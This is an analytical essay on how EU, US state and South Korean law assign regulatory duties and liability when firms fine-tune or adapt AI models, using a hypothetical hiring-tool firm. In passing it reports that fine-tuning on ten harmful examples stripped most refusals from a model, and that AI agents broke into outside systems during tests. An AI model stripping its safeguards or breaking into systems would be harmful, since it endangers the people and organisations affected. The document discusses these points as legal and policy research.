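A firm can change a model's purpose without changing the model itself. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that sends CVs and a job description to a general-purpose AI system and gets back a ranked shortlist. This example is almost identical to version A of the applicant-ranking tool. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it chose a high-risk use.

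The twelve-person firm couldn't easily avoid this by arguing that employers make the final decision. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not tools that profile people. Ranking applicants by their personal histories is profiling.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect whether the system meets those requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The original provider therefore has some control over which later changes count. For example, an employer can start using a tool for managers without making a substantial modification if the provider assessed it for every kind of job, but may not be able to if the provider assessed it only for warehouse staff.

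Deployers can become providers too. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department starts using the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The retailer has probably made a substantial modification, and the modified tool needs a new conformity assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the retailer could still reuse old tests for anything the changes didn't affect.

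### How much training makes a new model?

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission proposed in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original as an indicator of such a change.

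The guidelines estimate the computing power for many language models as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of calculations, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. If a fine-tuner trains the whole model, P is the same before and after, so it cancels out. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuner would have to use more than 5 trillion.

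The table shows this calculation for a model with 8 billion parameters and a firm with 5,000 old applications. It assumes that each application and each harmful example is about 1,000 tokens long, and that fine-tuners go through their data once.

| Training | Tokens | Calculations | Compared with the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times above |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | |
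| A fairly large fine-tune | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 times below |
| The firm's old applications | 5 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 million times below |
| Ten harmful examples | 10,000 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 500 million times below |

Under the guidelines' assumptions about an Nvidia H100 processor, the fine-tune on 100 million tokens would take one processor less than three hours. Reaching the one-third threshold would take about 135,000 processor hours, or $270,000 at $2 an hour. Few small firms would spend that much on fine-tuning.

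If a fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing power the original developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. These limits hardly help to catch small changes. Even if the model in version B had a trillion parameters, training it on the firm's applications would take only about 1/110,000 of the higher limit.

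Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so the computing power a modification uses is a very poor measure of its effect on safety. The Commission chose this measure because it wanted a figure that modifiers could easily check, and because it expected a modification above the threshold to involve enough new data to justify fresh documentation. It also acknowledged that few modifications would cross the threshold at present and described the test as mainly forward-looking. The test is reasonable for deciding who should document a model's training, but not for finding fine-tuned models that have become dangerous.

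The wording leaves some room to regulate smaller changes. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats whether a change is significant as the test and the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb. On that reading, someone who removed the refusals from one of the most capable open-weight models might have changed its systemic risk enough to become its provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing power. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

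The one-third test is hard to apply to merged models. When the Commission estimates a model's total training compute to judge whether it has systemic risk, it includes the compute used to train all the weights that were merged. If the one-third test counted compute the same way, someone who averaged two similar models could cross the threshold without doing any training.

In hosted fine-tuning, it isn't clear who is modifying the model. The guidelines suggest that this may depend on who controls the weights, which in version B is the developer. If the developer counts as the modifier, the tuned version would probably remain legally part of the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that under the guidelines, later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model.

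For most models, a modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and new training data, publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

### What the hiring firm would have to do

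Applied to the twelve-person firm, the two tests give the same result for all three versions of its tool:

| Version | Provider of a high-risk system? | Provider of a new general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|
| A: written instructions | Yes, because it ranks job applicants | No, because the firm does no training |
| B: hosted fine-tuning | Yes, for the same reason | No, because the training is far below the line |
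| C: fine-tuned open weights | Yes, for the same reason | No, because the training is far below the line |

In version C the firm builds the whole system itself from a bare model, so it is the system's provider even without Article 25.

As the provider of a high-risk system, the firm must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- check that its training and test data are suitable;
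- write technical documentation and instructions for employers;
- make sure the system keeps logs and that people can oversee it;
- make the system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose;
- carry out a conformity assessment, which the makers of hiring tools can do themselves, and register the system in an EU database;
- monitor the system after selling it and report serious incidents.

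Employers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that they are using it. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a small firm, the maximum is the lower of the two.

These duties suit the party that knows the product best, but they require far more than a firm with no safety staff is likely to manage without help. When checking the data as required, such a firm could discover that recruiters had penalised career breaks, but only if it thought to look for that.

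The two tests leave a large gap, because a fine-tuned product may be neither high-risk nor a new model. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model into a chatbot for teenagers would normally meet neither test, even if the fine-tuning badly weakened the model's refusals. The Act bans some manipulative practices and requires the firm to make clear that users are talking to an AI, but it wouldn't require the firm to repeat any safety tests after fine-tuning.

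### When the duties begin

The firm doesn't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

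The Act's rules for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A firm that turns a model into a hiring tool does not yet have any duties under the Act's high-risk rules.

The Act also largely exempts systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the firm starts selling its tool in 2027, it could avoid the new duties by not making significant design changes. This gives it a reason to put off major improvements, including a redesign that would stop the tool penalising parents.

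### What the original provider must hand over

When an adapter becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, the company that first supplied the system stops being its provider but must help the new provider. The Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

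The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could do this in its terms of use and would then owe the hiring firm nothing under this rule. The Commission may not always accept such a ban, though. In May 2026 it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which deal with whether a system is high-risk. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, explains that under this draft a ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's marketing or examples promote the banned use. It would be odd for the Commission to accept the same ban as an excuse for withholding information.

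Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it must agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. People who publish free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. In version C, the company that released the model would therefore need an agreement with the firm, but the volunteers behind a free program that extracts text from CVs would not.

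It's hard to see how that agreement would be reached, since the firm downloaded the model without speaking to anyone and Alibaba is unlikely to negotiate with everyone who downloads Qwen. Developers of free, open-source models are also exempt from preparing the documentation that other developers must give to firms building on their models, unless the model has systemic risk. So although the law formally includes open-weight developers, the firm in version C may get only what the model card contains. In versions A and B, the firm should get more if the developer sells access to its model, because the developer must then document the model's intended tasks, technical limits and integration requirements, and the source and selection of its training data.

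*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a second paper for CERRE, proposes that suppliers should have to help only if they have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Information would then pass along the chain of contracts. If the firm used a hosting company that offered someone else's model, it would ask the host, and the host would ask the model's developer. This is much more practical than expecting the firm to find every supplier, especially when an AI agent calls outside services that the firm didn't choose in advance.

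The proposal has two weaknesses. Article 25 doesn't mention requests between the host and the developer, so the firm would depend on a contract it had no part in negotiating. The proposal also wouldn't help in version C, where there is no contract to start from. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow duty. However, Schnurr is solely responsible for the conclusions, and the practical problem is real regardless of these companies' involvement.

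Suppliers can also refuse requests that go beyond what the provider needs to comply. The firm could reasonably ask how a developer tested its model for sex bias, but it probably couldn't ask for the model's source code. Schnurr suggests that suppliers publish general information, share more sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive ones only to a regulator or trusted third party. The last option would need further guidance or carefully written contracts, because Article 25 requires suppliers to inform the system's provider, not an intermediary.

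The Act doesn't seem to require adapters to tell the original provider about their modifications. If the hiring firm discovered that a model gave lower scores to applicants with career breaks, it could correct its own tool without warning the original provider, and other hiring tools built on the same model would still have the fault.

### Updates, connected systems and agents

A vendor can change a high-risk system without its customers doing anything. In Schnurr's example, a hiring-tool vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. This could be a substantial modification unless the vendor planned for such updates in its conformity assessment. In version A, the hiring firm is the vendor but doesn't control the update. If the developer retires the old model, the firm has to retest its tool with the replacement,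 perhaps at short notice.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. An employer might retrain the tool each year on the latest applications, which could slightly shift the tool's results for different groups. It might also use the vendor's settings page to change how much experience counts or to lower the score needed for the shortlist. These adjustments change who gets interviews without changing any code. The Act excludes changes from continuous learning that the provider planned for and documented in advance.

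When AI systems use one another's outputs, an update to one can cause problems in another that nobody has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of an operation, and its score affects both the advice on anaesthetics and the sensitivity of an alarm that monitors patients afterwards. The alarm's output helps staff allocate beds. Suppose the first vendor updates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The update may be an improvement that the system's conformity assessment allows for, but the alarm's maker tested the alarm with the old scores. A patient whose score has dropped could now get a less sensitive alarm. No vendor has made a substantial modification, and the hospital may be the only party that knows the systems are connected.

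AI agents raise a different problem because nobody may have chosen the high-risk use. An employer might give all its staff a general assistant, which recruiters might first use to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates. If the assistant can also plan and use other software, it might start sorting applicants as part of a broader task. Applying Article 25 means identifying who changed the system's purpose, but here the purpose emerged gradually from how people used the assistant and what it did by itself. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft extends its approach to connected systems and agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That could help classify the assistant as high-risk, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant's maker or the employer should be its provider.

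The May draft covers only classification, and guidance on the duties is to follow later (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification. Schnurr still described both as forthcoming in June 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published either by early December. Firms designing products for December 2027 have to guess about these cases.

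### Other ways to define a modification

A better test might measure what a change does instead of how much computing it takes. Schnurr suggests asking whether a change to a high-risk system adds functions that create new or greater risks, or significantly affects the system's performance, including its bias and robustness. The Commission could illustrate this with lists of changes that do and don't count, as the EU already does for software in medical devices. The Commission takes a similar approach to software updates in its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, where the test is whether an update makes new attacks possible or makes known risks more likely or more serious.

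These tests would cover a short fine-tune that made a hiring tool less fair. But an adapter has to measure the effect of a change to know whether the change creates new duties, so a careless firm that never tests its model would see no reason to think it had any. The computing-power test is much easier to apply, because a firm can work out the answer from its training bill.

One way to combine their advantages would be to require a short standard test after anyone fine-tunes a model meant for public use, and to apply further duties only if the model did significantly worse than the original. Williams and colleagues similarly propose regulating adapters who significantly weaken a model's safeguards, but the test would also identify those who do so by accident.

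A series of minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification, and Schnurr suggests checking for this periodically. An employer that retrains its hiring tool every year could compare it with the version the vendor originally assessed, not just with last year's.

### California, New York and Colorado

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, so a firm's duties depend heavily on the state. In 2024, California came close to enacting a rule about fine-tuning in Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and spending more than $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below those thresholds, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that the fine-tuned version didn't cause catastrophic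 harm.

The bill's threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of its threshold for training, close to the fraction the EU later chose, but the bill was much clearer than the EU's rules about who remained responsible for smaller changes. Opponents objected that companies releasing open weights would have to answer for what strangers did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings.

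A year later, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but deals mainly with disclosure. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Training the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took less than 1% of the threshold, so fine-tuning it would not bring the hiring firm under this law.

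Another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, covers much smaller modifications. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, and substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. The firm might therefore have to describe its old job applications in versions B and C, though not in version A. The firm could argue that the law doesn't apply because it covers systems for public use, while the firm sells only to employers.

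Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have spelled out how the state's existing ban on employment discrimination applies to automated hiring tools. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and evidence that they tested a tool for bias can matter if an applicant complains. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf may also be covered as the employer's agent. These rules apply whether or not anyone changed the model's weights.

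New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, resembles California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It applies to large developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, so the hiring firm has no duties under it either.

New York City, however, has regulated hiring tools since 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace its decisions about applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The auditor compares the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor wouldn't look at career breaks directly, but might find that women got lower scores if the tool marked them down because more of them had taken time off to care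 for children. The duty falls on the employer, but the firm will probably have to help, since employers in the city can't lawfully use the tool without an audit.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, treated companies as developers if they deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination and give deployers the information they needed to assess the system. Deployers had to assess the system's effects, tell people when it was helping to make an important decision about them, and let them appeal against an unfavourable one. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties unless they trained the system on their own data.

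Under this definition, fine-tuning on a few thousand biased hiring decisions could easily count as a modification, even though it is a millionth of the EU's threshold. But the word "foreseeable" would have caused arguments, because a firm with no specialists foresees less than one with a safety team. Colorado's legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, and kept debating how to replace it. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how a risk-based test could work than to what the law now requires of a firm in Colorado.

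### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, distinguishes companies that develop and provide AI from those that use someone else's AI to offer a product or service. It treats some uses, including recruitment, as high-impact. A company offering a high-impact product must have a plan for managing risks, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of what it has done.

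The hiring firm would have these duties in all three versions because it offers a high-impact product, so nobody would need to calculate how much training it had done. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), far lower than in Europe, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

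## Who pays when an adapted model causes harm?

Regulators enforce most of the duties in the AI Act and its American and Korean counterparts. They can fine a firm that breaks the rules, but a fine doesn't compensate the people the firm has harmed. Those people usually have to work out whom to sue and then bring a claim.

Suppose a small firm fine-tunes a developer's model into a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a clinic offers it to patients. The chatbot tells a patient to take far more than the safe dose, and she spends a week in hospital. She could sue the clinic, the firm or the developer, with up to three kinds of claim against each. In every case she must prove her injury and what caused it. The table shows what else she would normally have to prove, though the details vary between countries.

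| Defendant | Contract | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic (deployer) | The clinic broke a promise to her, such as a promise of competent advice | The clinic took too little care in choosing, checking or supervising the chatbot | Usually no claim, unless the clinic built or substantially modified the chatbot |
| Firm (adapter) | Usually no claim, because she has no contract with the firm | The firm should have foreseen the danger and skipped a reasonable precaution, such as testing again after fine-tuning | The chatbot was defective |
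| Model developer | Usually no claim, for the same reason | The developer should have foreseen the danger and skipped a reasonable precaution of its own | The model was defective and made the chatbot defective |

Negligence is hardest to prove against the developer. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer could hardly call that risk unforeseeable. But the patient would also have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. If the developer hosted the fine-tuning, the patient could point to automatically testing every tuned model for safety. If the firm downloaded the weights, the developer could have done little except publish a warning and a test for fine-tuners to run. The developer would also argue that the firm's changes caused the bad advice.

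### Software as a product in the EU

Product liability does not depend on whether anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is due to apply from 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 law. The new directive covers software, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

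People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the firm couldn't escape liability just by telling users that AI makes mistakes.

The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

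1. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
3. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
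4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

The directive may not cover the chatbot's advice, because it doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case under the old law about an Austrian newspaper whose health column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The firm could argue that its chatbot's advice is information too. The patient has a good reply, because the software produced the advice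 for her when it ran, and the directive expressly recognises that software can cause damage in this way. No court has yet decided between these arguments under the new law.

### Which company is the manufacturer?

The firm is the manufacturer of the chatbot and is liable for any defective component it built in. The developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. When both are liable, the patient can recover full compensation from either, which protects her if the firm can't pay.

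The developer has two main defences. It can prove that the fault lay in the chatbot's design and not in the model, or that the defect probably arose after it supplied the model. The second defence isn't available for software that remains under the developer's control, including updates, so a developer that hosts a model and replaces it with a worse version stays responsible for the change. In hosted fine-tuning, the developer does the training itself, so it would struggle to argue that the result was outside its control.

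Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If product safety law already defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. Because this test depends on a change's effects, it could cover training on ten harmful examples, unlike the one-third test for models under the AI Act.

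A modifier isn't liable if it proves that the defect was in a part it did not affect. This would be much harder for a fine-tuner to prove than for a company that refurbishes washing machines, because training can change a model's behaviour on subjects that appear nowhere in the new data. Manfred Paul raised a similar problem at Garmisch about customers' changes to software.

The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, but a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under it, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day. A firm that has sold its chatbot since 2025 could therefore come under the directive if it fine-tunes the model after that date.

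Deployers could also be liable as manufacturers, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that built its own chatbot and used it with patients, for example, could be liable as its maker. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small businesses, the Austrian communications consultant Januschewsky (2026) advises that using software only internally doesn't make a business a manufacturer. That is right for an accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but not for a business that develops the software it uses.

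### Open-weight models

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the firm had built its chatbot on a model from volunteers, the patient could hold the firm liable for a fault in that model but could not sue the volunteers under the directive.

Liability is less clear when a company such as Alibaba gives a model away. Uploading free software to a public site counts as supplying it commercially only if the upload is part of a commercial activity, which it can be even when the software costs nothing. A company that releases a model to attract customers to its paid services might therefore fall outside the exemption. Januschewsky suspects that a business purpose matters more than the lack of a price, but isn't certain. Some open-weight models may also not qualify as open-source, because the directive describes software that people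 can freely use, modify and share, and some licences, such as Google's for Gemma, forbid certain uses.

If the exemption doesn't apply, a literal reading of the directive could make a commercial developer liable for defects that strangers introduce by fine-tuning its model. A product remains within its manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises someone else to modify it, and most open licences authorise modification. A court might well reject this reading, since the directive also states that merely making integration technically possible isn't consent to it. But that passage concerns adding components, not changing the product itself.

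### How many countries are ready?

Each member state has to turn the directive into national law by 9 December. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but there was still no government bill on 4 December.

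These delays affect victims because a directive binds governments, and people generally can't enforce it against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient would have to rely on that country's existing law, though judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ. Under the directive, manufacturers can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, but countries may remove this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. Even where the defence exists, it is unlikely to help a small adapter much, because it depends on the knowledge available to the world rather than what the firm knew. A firm that had never heard of the research on fine-tuning could not plead ignorance.

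### What courts have decided

Very few rulings deal with harm from AI products, and none of the three best known settles how an adapter and a developer should share the cost.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held a deployer liable for its chatbot's error. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). The tribunal rejected this, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It did not consider who had built the chatbot or whether the airline could recover the money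 from them.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* bears more directly on the liability of suppliers. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked on language models before starting their company. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

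The judge let the claim against Google continue because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google supplied a component and took a substantial part in integrating it into the app. At that stage, the judge had to assume the allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and no court decided whether the app was defective or Google was responsible.

A developer that sells the same access to everyone is much less involved in each product than Google allegedly was with Character.AI. If courts follow this reasoning, a developer could increase its liability by helping a customer integrate a model. That would be bad for small adapters, who need the most help with safety.

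In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, a security researcher, the court rejected this argument because the summaries were an expression of Google's own business. Schneier welcomes the ruling but thinks that, if it stands, it could be devastating for the feature. He calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on a 10% error rate and more than 5 trillion searches a year. His figure is probably too high, because it assumes a summary for every search. Google both developed the model and ran the product, so the court did not need to divide liability between a developer and an adapter.

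All three cases support holding a company responsible for the AI products it offers to the public. They are much less useful to a company that wants its supplier to share the cost.

### How contracts move the loss

The contract between a developer and an adapter usually determines how they share the loss. A developer's terms typically include a disclaimer, stating that the developer makes no promise that the model is accurate or suitable, and a cap on what the developer will pay. They may also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims.

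OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, a typical example, generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI promised to indemnify customers against claims that its service infringed intellectual property rights, such as copyright, but not against claims of injury or discrimination. Customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the applications they built.

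OpenAI's indemnity still applied after fine-tuning, but it excluded claims to the extent that they arose from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI or from training data the customer had supplied. Suppose a fine-tuned model reproduces part of a novel. The customer should keep its protection if the novel was in OpenAI's original training data, but pays if it was in the customer's own examples. When nobody can tell where the text came from, the two companies may dispute who pays, and the customer usually has less money for lawyers.

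Open-weight licences offer adapters even less protection. The Apache licence, which covers many Qwen models, provides the model "as is" and excludes nearly all liability. Meta's licence for Llama 3 also requires users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of the model.

Under the new directive, none of these terms can reduce what an injured person receives, but they can affect which company finally pays. If the patient recovered her losses from the developer, the developer might demand the money back from the firm under the firm's indemnity. When a manufacturer builds in software from a company with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue, the directive lets the two agree that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from that company if the software is defective. Such an agreement would help the firm if a large health company built the firm's chatbot into a bigger product,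 but not in a dispute with the model's developer.

Companies also have more freedom to decide by contract who bears a loss when the loss is only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive wouldn't change this, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

### The hiring firm in versions A and C

The same limit defeats the rejected job applicant. Lost wages are a purely financial loss, and the directive also states that discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. An applicant could try to claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but would have to show that a defect in the tool caused it. In that unusual case, the directive would treat the two versions of the tool differently:

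| | Version A: written instructions | Version C: fine-tuned open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Liable as manufacturer, including for a defective model | The same, and also for defects its fine-tuning introduced |
| The developer | Liable if the model was defective, including after an update | Exempt if it released the model non-commercially; otherwise it can argue that the defect came from fine-tuning |
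| What the firm can recover from the developer by contract | At most the cap | Usually nothing |

A discrimination claim is more promising, and the applicant would normally bring it against the employer first. Marking people down for career breaks can be indirect sex discrimination if it mainly disadvantages women and the employer can't justify it. In the EU, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Those facts are hard to get. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information.

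Job applicants in the United States may also be able to sue the company that supplied the tool. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs, proceed with a claim that the software company Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening tools. The judge did not decide whether the tools discriminated, and the ruling concerned the seller of the finished tool, not the developer of a model inside it.

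Suppose a court orders an employer to pay a group of applicants $300,000. The employer's contract lets it recover the full amount from the twelve-person firm, but the firm has only $200,000 in assets. In version A, the developer's liability is capped at the $6,000 the firm paid it in the past year. Even if the developer pays the full $6,000, the employer loses $94,000 and the firm goes bankrupt. In version C, the developer pays nothing and the employer loses $100,000. The outcome is almost the same, even though the firm in version A could neither inspect nor change the model's weights.

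### Calls for a new liability law in Europe

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the applicant by making it easier to sue for negligence over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission's examples included discrimination in recruitment. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

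The idea returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems during tests. In a European Parliament debate in October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the new law to cover testing and development too. This would extend liability considerably, because product liability generally begins only when a product reaches the market or enters service.

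Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act was already a full rulebook and that parts of it did not yet apply. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

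Kokalari has a point about timing. No court has yet applied the new product rules to AI, and small adapters would have to follow another law before anyone knew how the existing ones worked. However, the AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it gives regulators powers over the makers of hiring tools from December 2027 but gives rejected applicants no right to compensation.

### The American dispute

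US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new regulations (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. In October 2026 his new AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they failed to.

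Relying on existing law saves Congress from defining a safe model in advance, but courts have hardly begun to define one either. Legal experts told Eastland that current product liability and cybersecurity laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, called it "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Precedents may come slowly, because the companies in the most revealing cases tend to settle, as Character Technologies and the maker of the Therac-25 did.

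Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want new legislation and have proposed civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models that people misuse. A court would still have to divide the blame between makers and users in each case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a narrower framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a rule would cover few adapters except those who fine-tune one of the most capable models.

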